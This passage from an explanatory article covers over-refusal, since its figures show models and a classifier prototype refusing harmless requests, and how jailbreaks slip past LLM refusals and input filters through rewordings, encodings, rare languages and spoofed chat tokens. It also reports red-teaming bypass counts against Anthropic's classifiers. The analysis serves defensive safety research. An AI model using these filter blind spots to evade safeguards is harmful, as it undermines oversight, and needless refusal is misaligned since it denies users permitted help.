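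Pushing a model's activations along either direction could make it refuse harmless requests. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction did so in up to 94 per cent of cases and the refusal direction in up to 100 per cent. To separate their effects, Zhao and colleagues asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" otherwise. For harmless requests, pushing along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No", which is also how a refusal might begin. This is good evidence that the two directions have different functions, because they favour opposite answers in this test.

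A simple invented model shows how this permits several kinds of failure. Let *h* be the strength of the harm signal, *g* how strongly the model's training links that signal to refusal for this form of request, and *c* the pull towards answering. The model refuses if

$$g \times h - c > 0.5$$

| Case | *h* | *g* | *c* | Result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.71 | Refuses |
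| Harm recognised, weak link to refusal | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.30 | Answers |
| Harm missed | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.17 | Answers |
| Competing objectives | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.31 | Answers |

Mismatched generalisation could lower *h*, *g* or both. A monitor that reads *h* directly can catch a request when only the link is weak, but not when the model fails to recognise the harm.

Zhao and colleagues' figures suggest that models sometimes accept requests they register as harmful and sometimes fail to register the harm. Llama 2's activations indicated harm in 93.9 per cent of the harmful requests it accepted, compared with 59.3 per cent for Llama 3 and 54.6 per cent for Qwen2, where chance would give 50. Llama 2 therefore nearly always registered the harm in requests it answered, but the evidence that the other two did so is much weaker. For one family of rewordings that got past the refusals,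 the activations indicated harm in 42 to 75 per cent of the requests, depending on the model, so some rewordings change how a model represents the request.

The same separation helps explain over-refusal. When the models refused harmless requests that contained alarming words, their activations represented 78.5 to 100 per cent of those requests as harmless. In these cases, the wording seems to have triggered a refusal without the model representing the request as harmful.

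It is less clear which step fails in rarely used languages. Wang and colleagues measured activations at the stage that determines whether the model refuses, and they note that the model detects harm earlier. If harmful and harmless requests are poorly separated at that stage, the model may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it without producing a refusal signal. Repeating Zhao and colleagues' comparison of accepted and refused requests in each language would help distinguish these two failures.

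### Training on more kinds of request

The obvious remedy is to include more forms of language in the refusal data. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) found that adding reworded examples to GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal data closed one such gap but raised its refusal rate on borderline harmless requests from 3 to 22 per cent.

An experiment with very small networks suggests one way that refusals can spread to tasks a model should still perform. Bruijns, Rubruck and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning*, taught two-layer networks to copy either the first or the last symbol of a string, then trained them to refuse one task. When pretraining had mixed the tasks evenly from the start, the networks used the same pathway for both, and refusals spread to the other task. When one task had dominated early in pretraining, the networks used more separate pathways and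 refusals spread much less.

Harmful requests and their harmless lookalikes may share pathways in large models too, but copying symbols is very different from judging a request. The even mixture also made learning less reliable, and only 22 of 100 networks learned both tasks well enough for the comparison. Still, the experiment shows that over-refusal can depend on how pretraining organised the network as well as on the choice of refusal examples.

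Translating the English examples is only a first step towards covering other languages. Vij and colleagues found that literal translations often lose cultural context, and that a prompt meant to test for harm may ask for something legal in another country. They recommend data written in each language, but this is expensive and still covers only the languages and kinds of request that developers think to include.

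### Reasoning about a written policy

Deliberative alignment, a method from OpenAI (Guan et al., 2024), teaches a model the rules behind refusals as well as examples of them. A model receives a request with the relevant part of a written safety policy and writes a chain of thought that applies the policy, then an answer. Another model scores the results against the policy, and the developers keep the good ones for supervised fine-tuning. They leave the policy out of the fine-tuning prompts, so the model has to learn to recall and apply it. They then train the model with reinforcement learning, using rewards from a judge model that is given the policy.

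This could help with mismatched generalisation because the model can restate an unusual request in plain words before it decides whether to refuse. On the map, restating the request moves it from the ring towards the centre, where refusals are reliable. Writing that a request is harmful also makes a refusal more likely to follow, which could strengthen a weak link between recognising harm and refusing.

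Guan and colleagues report that models trained this way resisted attacks better and refused fewer harmless requests, and that the training generalised better to unfamiliar situations. These results come from the models' own developer. The open reasoning models that Ri and colleagues tested did not improve on both attack resistance and refusals of harmless requests, so reasoning before answering is evidently not enough without the right training. A model that misses the harm in a request may also never bring up the relevant rule.

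### Judging the answer instead of the request

A refusal is an all-or-nothing decision about a request, often before the model knows what its answer would contain. This works badly for ambiguous requests, such as the earlier example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological threats. Safe completions, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in 2025, shift the judgement to the answer. Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe a reward that multiplies the answer's helpfulness by its safety:

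$$\text{reward} = \text{helpfulness} \times \text{safety}$$

Suppose a full answer with dangerous details scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.2 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.2. A general explanation without the dangerous details might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.6. Training then favours the general explanation, and the model can give it without classifying the user as a student or an attacker.

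Yuan and colleagues report that this training made models safer, especially on requests with both legitimate and harmful uses, and also more helpful. The remaining failures were less severe. Rewording should also matter less, because a dangerous answer gets no reward however innocent the request sounds. But the model is rewarded only on the requests used in training, so it still has to generalise to others. A user who writes in Tajik will probably get an answer in Tajik, so judging the answer doesn't remove the language gap.

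Both methods also depend on a judge model, whose mistakes vary by language. In tests by Vij and colleagues, a judge model disagreed with human annotators on 18.9 per cent of answers in Japanese and 15.0 per cent in Telugu. The most common disagreements were over answers that opened with a warning and then gave harmful content, which the judge accepted. If a judge with this weakness supplied the rewards, training could teach a model to add warnings to harmful answers instead of leaving out the harmful content.

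Bengio and colleagues report that attacks on safeguards succeed less often than they used to, though still relatively often. It is less clear whether the gap between languages has narrowed in the newest models, because *LSR* tested a model from 2025, and Ivanova's results, published in October 2026, come from one released in 2024.

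## Filters that read the text before the model does

Every input filter relies on indirect signs of harm. A word list searches the text for particular strings, a perplexity test measures how badly a small language model predicts it, and a classifier applies patterns learned from labelled examples. The signs a filter uses determine which harmful requests it misses and which harmless ones it blocks.

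### Matching strings

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes syntactic rules, which concern the characters in a text, from semantic rules, which concern its meaning. A program can check exactly whether a text follows the syntactic rule "contains no word from this list", but a word list can only approximate the semantic rule "gives no instructions for a crime".

Word lists therefore work best when the strings themselves are the problem, as with the fixed markers that separate the turns of a chat. If a user's message contains such a marker and the tokeniser converts it into the reserved token, the model may treat part of the message as someone else's turn. *Nameless Tokenization* (2026) tested 16,415 altered spellings of these markers. With no defence, 27.3 per cent still produced a reserved token. Switching on an existing tokeniser setting reduced this to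 5.1 per cent, though the figure for Qwen3.8-27B was 18.3 per cent.

Filters that listed the forbidden strings blocked all of the altered spellings, but they also delete or replace those strings in harmless text, such as a programmer's question about chat formats. *Nameless Tokenization* instead changes the tokeniser so that user text can't produce a reserved token. This also stopped all of the altered spellings, and it leaves the text intact.

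No short list of strings covers a harmful topic. A filter could instead accept only inputs from an approved list, which would suit a system with few valid inputs, such as a ticket machine, better than a chatbot. Glukhov and colleagues note that this would prevent surprises but make the model much less useful.

### Measuring surprise

Perplexity is the next-token loss *L* averaged over the *n* tokens of a text, then converted from a logarithm back into an ordinary number:

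$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right) = e^{L/n}$$

A perplexity of 100 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a choice among 100 equally likely ones. The three tokens that continued the proverb about the kingdom of the blind had a total loss of 0.82, so their perplexity is e<sup>0.82/3</sup>, or about 1.3. The stray space raised the loss on "one" to 14.5. If the other two losses stay the same, the total is 15.3 and the perplexity is about 164, so a single typing error can give a harmless text a very high perplexity.

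*Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example of how little perplexity depends on meaning. GPT-2 assigns a perplexity of 137 to "This film is good" and 237 to "This film is bad", which means the opposite. The misspelled "This film is goodd" has a perplexity of 1,045, although any reader would understand it as "This film is good".

Perplexity tests became popular as a defence against attacks in which a program searches for a string of tokens that stops a model from refusing. These strings are usually gibberish. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five chat models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, using each model to score its own input. One version scored the whole prompt, and another scored windows of ten tokens to stop a long ordinary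 text from masking a short strange passage. The whole-prompt filter let through at most 1 per cent of the prompts containing these strings, and the windowed filter caught them all.

Their threshold was the highest perplexity of any request in AdvBench, a set of plainly worded harmful requests, so all of those requests passed the filter. The filter was meant to detect gibberish, and the model relied on refusal training to reject readable harmful requests.

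When the search program also optimised for low perplexity, it had trouble finding strings that passed the filter and still worked. This result is encouraging, but it depends on the search methods of 2023, and Jain and colleagues leave open whether better ones would succeed.

False alarms are a more immediate problem. On average, the whole-prompt filter flagged 6.3 per cent of ordinary instructions and the windowed filter flagged 8.9 per cent. The windowed rate ranged from 2.5 per cent for ChatGLM to 16.2 per cent for Guanaco. Alon and Kamfonas (2023) scored text with GPT-2 in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* and also found that false alarms were a significant problem across many kinds of ordinary prompt.

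Code, web addresses and mathematics often cause false alarms, according to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), Google's account of protecting its models against hostile instructions in the material they process. The filter caught unreadable strings but performed poorly on readable text, and one family of attacks written in readable English still succeeded 99.8 per cent of the time.

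A filter's results also depend on the text its scoring model was trained on. *Luminol-AIDetect* (2026), which uses perplexity to detect machine-written text, found that GPT-2 gives weaker and less stable estimates for languages other than English. A filter built on GPT-2 may therefore react to a prompt's language rather than the user's intent.

Jain and colleagues conclude that rejecting every flagged prompt would be unworkable and suggest passing flagged prompts to other defences. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* describes a later method that uses neighbouring tokens to help mark individual suspicious ones. The next check could then focus on one part of the prompt.

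### Counting characters per token

A perplexity test needs a language model. In October 2025, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, proposed a test for encoded text that needs only a tokeniser:

$$\text{CPT} = \frac{\text{number of characters}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Encoding destroys the frequent strings for which BPE has long tokens, so the ratio falls. The toy tokeniser from the beginning shows the effect in its purest form. It turns *lowest newest* into three tokens, but it can't apply a single merge if the letters of each word are shuffled at random into *wtsoel ntewse*. For a full-size tokeniser, Zychlinski and Kainan compare part of Martin Luther King's "I have a dream" speech with the same passage in a shift cipher:

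| Tokeniser | Text | Characters | Tokens | Characters per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy | *lowest newest* | 14 | 3 | 4.7 |
| Toy | *wtsoel ntewse* | 14 | 14 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | Speech in English | 613 | 128 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o | Speech in a shift cipher | 613 | 294 | 2.1 |

(The toy counts include the two dots that mark the ends of words.) The ciphered speech doesn't fall all the way to 1 because GPT-4o's much larger vocabulary contains many short letter combinations that also appear in ciphered text by chance.

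The filter flags a text if its ratio falls below a threshold. To set the threshold, Zychlinski and Kainan collected 19,816 English prompts from seven public datasets and rewrote each one in each of five common encodings, which made about 120,000 texts in all. For each of four tokenisers, they chose the threshold that best separated ordinary prompts from encoded ones.

| Tokeniser | Vocabulary | Threshold | Accuracy |
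|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 151,000 | 2.69 | 99.8% |
| GPT-4o | 200,000 | 2.92 | 99.8% |
| Llama 3.2 | 128,000 | 2.71 | 99.9% |
| Gemma 3 | 262,000 | 2.81 | 99.7% |

These results are impressive for such a simple test, which worked on texts as short as about three tokens. But 84 per cent of the texts were encoded, so a filter that flagged everything would have been right that often. For GPT-4o, an accuracy of 99.8 per cent means about 240 errors. If all of those were ordinary prompts wrongly flagged, the false-alarm rate would be 1.2 per cent. Encoded requests are presumably rare in real traffic, so at that rate most alarms could be false.

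Zychlinski and Kainan also appear to have measured accuracy on the prompts they used to choose the thresholds. This probably makes little difference, since they had 120,000 texts and only one number to fit. It matters more that all the original prompts were in English and came from only seven collections.

A filter that computes one ratio for the whole prompt can miss a short encoded passage. Suppose a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens averaging 4.8 characters and 10 encoded tokens averaging 2.1. The average over all 110 is 4.6, far above the threshold. Zychlinski and Kainan therefore propose a sliding window, which computes the ratio for every run of five tokens.

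They illustrate the window with one example and don't report how often it raises false alarms. Short English words alone could cause quite a few. The phrase ", and I am a" normally splits into five tokens of 1, 4, 2, 3 and 2 characters, including spaces. That is an average of 12/5 = 2.4 characters per token, below all four thresholds. Requiring several windows in a row to fall below the threshold would avoid many of these alarms, but the filter would then miss shorter encoded passages.

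### Ordinary text with short tokens

A tokeniser can cut a text into short pieces for many harmless reasons. *HTTP2vec* (2021), which describes a system for detecting suspicious web traffic, notes that many short tokens don't necessarily indicate anything abnormal. The system uses a tokeniser trained on the traffic itself to avoid false alarms. A general-purpose tokeniser can't be tailored to every user's text, so rare surnames, chemical names and product codes may lower the ratio.

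Numbers can also lower the ratio of characters to tokens. Llama's tokeniser puts at most three digits in a token, so the ten-digit number 8492079913 makes four tokens. Its ratio is 2.5, which is below Llama's threshold of 2.71. Program code can have a low ratio too, because it is full of brackets and operators. The line "x = a[i] + 1" has 12 characters, so with GPT-4o's threshold it passes only if the tokeniser splits its eight symbols into four tokens or fewer. A long prompt with one number or one line of code would still pass, but a page of code or a table of figures might not.

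The most serious false alarms come from other languages. Zychlinski and Kainan found that the ratio was much worse at separating encoded English from ordinary Chinese and Arabic. In Chinese, false alarms would occur even with an ideal tokeniser, because many words have only one or two characters. A token covering a whole two-character word has a ratio of 2 and would count as encoded. Qwen's tokeniser splits Gujarati almost into single characters, so nearly any Gujarati prompt would fall below its threshold.

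Zychlinski and Kainan's remedy is to run GPT-2's tokeniser as well. Its vocabulary comes mainly from English text, so it often splits a Chinese character across several tokens, each of which displays as at least one character when decoded alone. A three-character Chinese greeting makes six GPT-2 tokens, so the decoded pieces total at least six characters, twice the length of the text. For ordinary English, the total equals the length of the text. A filter can use this difference to recognise prompts in other scripts and exempt them from the threshold, but it then has no test for encoded text in those scripts. Zychlinski and Kainan leave that case aside because they know of no firm evidence that such attacks succeed. They also did not test languages such as Hungarian or Yoruba, which use the Latin alphabet but have little text in most tokenisers' training data.

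For English, characters per token separated encoded prompts from ordinary ones more clearly than perplexity did. Zychlinski and Kainan compared the two using three small models, with 270 million to 1.7 billion parameters. One likely reason is that encoded text isn't always hard to predict. In a long string of zeros and ones with one digit per token, there are soon only two likely next tokens, so the perplexity is about 2.

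A reworded request in fluent English passes both tests easily because its common words and plausible word order give it low perplexity and long tokens. A puzzle fan who pastes in a harmless cipher, however, will trigger the filter. Characters per token is a good test of whether an English text is encoded, but it doesn't show what the text asks for. It is therefore better to examine a flagged prompt more closely than to reject it automatically.

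### Classifiers with their own tokenisers

A classifier can learn to recognise a request in many wordings. Meta's model card *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* describes one such filter, a small open classifier that labels text as either benign or malicious. It has 86 million parameters, about a hundredth as many as an 8-billion-parameter model. Meta trained it on web text, ordinary prompts, known attacks, synthetic attacks and the results of attempts to defeat earlier versions.

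Two filters with similar AUCs (another name for AUROC) can catch very different shares of attacks at a low false-alarm rate. Meta's first version had an AUC of 0.987 in English, but it caught only 21.2 per cent of attacks when the threshold was set to flag 1 per cent of harmless prompts. Some harmless prompts must have had very high scores, which forced the threshold up. The second version had an AUC of 0.998, only slightly higher, but caught 97.5 per cent of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Meta credits a change to the training loss that discourages extreme scores on harmless prompts. Meta measured these results on its own private benchmark, though it used different datasets from those in training.

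The classifier flags text as "malicious" only if it contains an explicit attempt to override a model's earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt would cause harm. Plainly worded harmful requests are outside its scope, so a developer needs another filter for them.

How well a classifier works across languages also depends on its pretraining. Meta offers a smaller version with 22 million parameters that takes about a fifth of the time. Its AUC was 0.995 in English but 0.942 across several languages, where the larger version scored 0.995. The smaller version was built on a model with no multilingual pretraining. The gap between such a filter and the model it protects is another example of mismatched generalisation.

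The tokeniser can add to the mismatch, because a classifier that splits text into tokens differently from the model it protects can produce a different result on the same text. Meta modified the classifier's tokeniser to make it less sensitive to unusual segmentations. *LlamaFirewall* (2025), the paper on the larger security system that includes the classifier, gives the same reason. The model card doesn't separate the effect of the tokeniser change from the effects of the new data and loss.

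*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) proposes the more general remedy of training on many segmentations of the same text. It argues that a classifier trained only on the canonical segmentation becomes too sensitive to it. Training on many segmentations did not reduce the relative loss in the multilingual experiment with Qwen3-8B, so the benefit probably depends on how much of this training a model gets and when.

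### Giving the filter and the model the same text

Developers can remove some disagreements between the filter and the model before either runs. Two texts can look identical on a screen but consist of different characters. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, has two ways to write the é in *café*. One is a single character, which takes two bytes in the common UTF-8 format (C3 A9). The other is a plain *e* followed by a separate accent, which takes three (65 CC 81). A byte-level tokeniser such as the one in *Supernova* (2025) starts from these bytes, so the two spellings can become different tokens. A word list that contains only one spelling will miss the other.

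Unicode normalisation converts such variants to one of four standard forms. NFC combines letters and accents into single characters where it can, and NFD separates them. NFKC and NFKD do the same but also replace many stylistic variants with plain characters, so the joined "ﬁ" becomes the separate letters *f* and *i*.

The two stronger forms remove more differences but can change the meaning. For example, they turn 10² into 102, which would be a serious error in a physics question. Developers therefore have to choose a form that suits their service, and a mathematics chatbot may need NFC.

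The system should normalise the text once, as soon as it arrives, then give that version to both the filter and the model. If it normalises only the filter's copy, or normalises the text after filtering, the model receives a version that the filter never checked. Normalising the text again to the same form leaves it unchanged.

Normalisation removes differences in how a computer stores the text, so the filter's remaining errors come from its training or its design. It doesn't undo a cipher, translate a request or recognise a paraphrase.

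A filter can go further and rewrite the whole prompt. Jain and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase each prompt, hoping the paraphrase would keep ordinary instructions but drop strings of gibberish. This worked well in most settings but sometimes made the answers worse. They therefore recommend combining it with a detector, so that a false alarm leads to a slightly worse answer instead of a rejection. Paraphrasing doesn't filter out harmful requests written in fluent language, because a faithful paraphrase keeps their meaning.

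### Why a cheap filter can't catch everything

Better training and cleaner input can make a filter miss less, but two groups have argued that no external filter can be perfect. Glukhov and colleagues start from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science. By this theorem, no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do. Prompts and answers can contain programs, so no filter can always determine whether those programs would do something forbidden.

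The theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it doesn't strictly apply to real computers and prompts, which are finite. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge this, but point to malware detection as evidence that the problem is still hard in practice.

They also prove a result about output filters for texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can apply any reversible rewriting to its answer and that the user may know how to undo it. It also requires a filter to forbid every rewriting of a forbidden text, since the user could recover the original. Any text within the length limit could be a rewriting of any other, so a filter that forbids one text must forbid them all.

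The proof is sound, but its requirement is too strict to guide practice well. It would forbid a soup recipe because someone might have a key that turns it into something dangerous. A real filter can use the probable meaning of a text and what the user asked for. Models also make mistakes when they rewrite text by a rule, as the results on ciphers showed, although Glukhov and colleagues point out that tools can remove this limitation. They don't claim to have proved that filtering inputs is impossible.

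Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, do prove a result about input filters. They make these assumptions:

- The model is powerful and untrusted, and some prompts lead it to produce harmful answers.
- There are a great many innocent prompts, and the filter must accept nearly all of them.
- The developers can query the model while training the filter, but in use the filter has no full access to the model's internals and runs much faster than the model.
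- Time-lock puzzles exist. These are messages that a sender can lock quickly but that nobody can open without a long computation, even with many processors working at once. Cryptographers have proposed several, whose security rests on mathematical problems that they believe to be hard.

Under these assumptions, the theorem shows that for any source of innocent prompts, there can be a model and a source of harmful prompts that no such filter can tell apart from the innocent ones. The model has enough time to do the computation that extracts the harmful request, but the filter has to decide before it could finish that computation.

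A short calculation shows what this means for a filter *F*. If it can't tell the two kinds of prompt apart, its acceptance rates for them differ by at most some tiny number ε:

$$\left| \Pr[F \text{ accepts an innocent prompt}] - \Pr[F \text{ accepts a harmful prompt}] \right| \le \varepsilon$$

If the filter accepts 99 per cent of innocent prompts and ε is 0.001, it accepts at least 98.9 per cent of the harmful ones. It can only block more of them by blocking almost as large a share of the innocent prompts, and more training data wouldn't help.

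The result depends on the filter having less computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that a filter as powerful as the model could replace it, and that someone would then have to make sure the filter itself was safe. This argument isn't decisive, because a developer could train a second copy of the model to judge requests and accept twice the computation per request. But most filters have to use little computation, since they run on all traffic.

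Using a filter that needs little compute to select prompts for one that needs more doesn't avoid the problem either. In the situation that the theorem describes, the first filter can't distinguish harmful prompts from innocent ones, so it would send them on no more often than innocent ones. Sending a random sample of prompts to the second filter would catch some harmful ones, but only in proportion to the size of the sample.

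Ball and colleagues also show that if the model cooperates with malicious users through secret or public keys, even filters with far more computing time fail. Filters that edit prompts instead of rejecting them also face limits, at least for certain kinds of edit, so normalising or paraphrasing prompts is not guaranteed to work. A separate theorem about the limits of output filters holds even if the filter runs for longer than the model, but only where the harm in an answer is hard to recognise. Ball and colleagues note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise.

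### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that some models can't be made safe by an external input filter, but not that any existing model is one of them. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but argue that contrived weaknesses deserve attention. They cite the 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves took more than 60 million dollars through a flaw that had seemed purely theoretical.

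That is a good reason to be cautious, but the theorem only rules out a method that would work for every model. A filter could still work very well for one particular model, whose abilities developers can test. Ball and colleagues' conclusion that filtering harmful inputs without access to the model's internals is impossible in principle is therefore stronger than the theorem supports.

The theorem concerns the worst case, so it also gives no estimate of how often real attackers would succeed. A filter that stops 97.5 per cent of known attacks with few false alarms is useful even if some prompts will always get past it. Experiments so far give little evidence of how low the failure rate can go. Dutt, Mao and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering*, found that the rate of harmful outputs fell as filters used more computing power but levelled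 off above zero. However, they identified harm by keywords, which are weak evidence of what the outputs meant.

The theorem also doesn't cover filters that share the model's own computation, such as classifiers that use its activations. These filters can use the model's work without repeating it, so one assumption of the proof doesn't apply to them. Whether they work has to be tested by experiment.

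Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating misuse as a security problem, by limiting access and monitoring users as well as filtering text. Monitoring helps because a filter that misses some messages can still identify a persistent attacker. If it has an independent 50% chance of catching each harmful request, it misses ten in a row with probability 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a thousand. But an attacker who finds a wording that works will reuse it, so those requests are no longer independent.

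## Classifiers that read the whole exchange and the model's internal state

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to improve filters by training them on more varied data and giving them more than the request as input. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system trained on examples that language models wrote in many wordings and languages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its successor, which also reads the activations of the model it protects. Both systems target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons rather than harmful requests in general.

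### Training data from written rules

The training data starts from a constitution, a list of rules about what the classifiers should allow and block. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, allow explanations of school chemistry but forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. A model without refusal training writes questions for each rule and answers them, and another model removes any refusals. Each example gets its label from the rule it was written for, so nobody has to judge every example by hand.

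A program then translates the examples into other languages, paraphrases them, rewrites them in the style of known attacks, or does several of these at once. The meaning stays the same, so the label does too. Putting each of 1,000 questions into ten languages and five styles would make 50,000 training examples. A model also generates new attacks from descriptions of old ones.

This directly addresses mismatched generalisation by adding kinds of language that are rare in ordinary safety data. Sharma and colleagues rewrote harmless examples as well as harmful ones, because otherwise a classifier could learn that any translated or oddly worded question is harmful.

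With a fixed limit on false alarms, classifiers generally caught more attacks when their training data included more kinds of rewriting. Larger classifiers and larger datasets also helped. On kinds of attack left out of the training data, the full system blocked over 95 per cent of attempts, while Claude's own refusal training blocked 14 per cent.

Part of that success comes from checking the answer, which may look plainly harmful even when the request's wording is unfamiliar. Sharma and colleagues also suspect some of these attacks made Claude's answers worse in ways that looked suspicious.

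### The first system under attack

The first system has separate classifiers for the request and the answer. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful and stops the answer if the estimate is too high. In 117 of 10,000 attacks, harmful content had already appeared before the classifier stopped the answer.

Anthropic tested a prototype by red-teaming, which means having people try to break it. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal bypass, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all harmful questions in a field. About 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's. However, the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic, which made it impractical.

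Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an improved version of its classifiers increased refusals by 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a rise of 0.38 percentage points that was not statistically significant. The classifiers added 23.7 per cent to the cost of running the model.

Anthropic then gave the public a week to try to get past a version designed to block questions about chemical weapons. Nobody beat it in the first five days, but by the end four of the 339 participants had got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a universal bypass. Participants spent about 3,700 hours on it in total, so the system made attacks much harder but not impossible.

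### Judging the request and answer together

The first system judged requests and answers separately, so it could miss harm that was apparent only when the two were read together. Attacks on it often made the protected model less capable. One lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 74.2 per cent to 49 per cent, and another lowered it to 32.3 per cent. The size of the loss varies, though, and Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce the model's capability less.

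The exchange classifier checks the request first, then checks the request and answer together as the model writes the answer. In red-teaming, it had 2 serious bypasses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for a rebuilt version of the first system. A bypass counts as serious if it gets answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The exchange classifier needed about 50 per cent more computation because a larger model had to read the answers.

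To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. The smaller classifier reads every exchange and passes on only the suspicious ones. Since it doesn't refuse anything itself, it can raise many false alarms without annoying users.

The first-stage classifier used about a third as much compute as the larger second-stage classifier and passed on about 10 per cent of traffic. Average compute was therefore 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 of what the second stage would use if it read everything. The first stage accounted for 77 per cent of that, so reducing its compute would save the most.

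### A linear probe as the first stage

The final system uses a linear probe as its first stage. At each token *t*, it computes a score and turns it into a probability that the exchange is harmful:

$$z_t = w \cdot \psi_t + b, \qquad p_t = \sigma(z_t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z_t}}$$

Here ψ<sub>t</sub> is the list of the model's activations at that token from all the layers. Training sets the constant *b* and the list *w*, which has one weight for each activation. The probe is called linear because its score is a weighted sum plus a constant. A score of 0 means a probability of one half.

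The model has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds very little work. A probe that reads 46 layers of 4,096 activations each needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training is complicated by the fact that each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges can begin with the same harmless words, and only one may turn harmful later. An ordinary loss would push the probe towards a probability of one half throughout the shared opening, although nothing harmful has happened yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight the loss at each position by

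$$a_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}}$$

where z̄<sub>t</sub> is the averaged score. If a harmful exchange has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, the weights are about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998. The harmless opening hardly affects the loss. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets nearly all the weight, so training corrects it strongly. That suits a system in which one alarm can stop an answer.

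### One exchange from start to finish

Suppose a nursing student asks how hospitals treat nerve agent poisoning. In this invented example, the probe passes the exchange on if its average score is above 0, and the system stops the answer if the final score is above 1.5.

One alarming word in the request has a score of 6, but the other fifteen tokens in the window have scores of −3. The average is (6 − 45)/16, or about −2.4, so the model starts to answer. As the answer describes what the poison does to the body, the average rises to 1.0, and the probe passes the exchange to the second-stage classifier. The classifier reads the request and the answer so far and gives a score of −3.0. The system combines the two scores with the weights that Cunningham and colleagues report:

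$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55 \times 1.0 + 0.45 \times (-3.0) = -0.8$$

This is below 1.5, so the student gets the rest of the answer. With the same thresholds, other exchanges might go like this:

| Exchange | Probe | Classifier | Final score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | −5.0 | not run | none | Answer continues |
| Harmful, but worded so that the classifier misses it | 4.0 | −1.0 | 1.75 | Answer stops |
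| Harmful, but missed by the probe | −2.0 | not run | none | Answer continues |

In the second row, the probe makes up for the classifier's mistake. The classifier can't make up for the probe's mistake in the third row because it never receives the exchange. But the probe keeps processing the answer as it grows, so it may still detect the harm later.

### What Anthropic measured

These are Anthropic's own measurements of the successive systems:

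| System | Relative cost | Serious bypasses | Attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system, rebuilt | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, no probe | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The final system needs over 40 times less computation than the exchange classifier alone. Some of that reduction comes from newer models and more efficient software. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the system would add about 1 per cent to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.

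In December 2025, the system monitored traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a month. The probe sent about 5.5 per cent of it on for further checks, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent. Anthropic calls this an 87 per cent drop from the earlier 0.38 per cent, but the figures aren't comparable because the earlier one was an increase in refusals, measured in a sample of 5,000 conversations with another model and with rules only for chemical weapons. The drop is about a third when compared with the rebuilt first system, which refused 0.073 per cent of traffic. The two versions without a probe refused even less. Some of the requests flagged in December may have been harmful, so the false-alarm rate may be lower than 0.05 per cent.

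Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious bypass but no universal one. At the first system's rate, the same number of attempts would produce 3.7 serious bypasses on average, with about a 12 per cent chance of one or none. The lower count is encouraging, but chance could explain it. The differences between the three later systems are too small to rank them by robustness.

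Finding no universal bypass in such a programme is also limited evidence that none exists. Participants in Anthropic's bounty programme tested the two-stage version without a probe and found no universal bypass that produced answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme did find universal bypasses for that version, but only with a lot of effort and automated tools.

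### Why activations help, and when they might not

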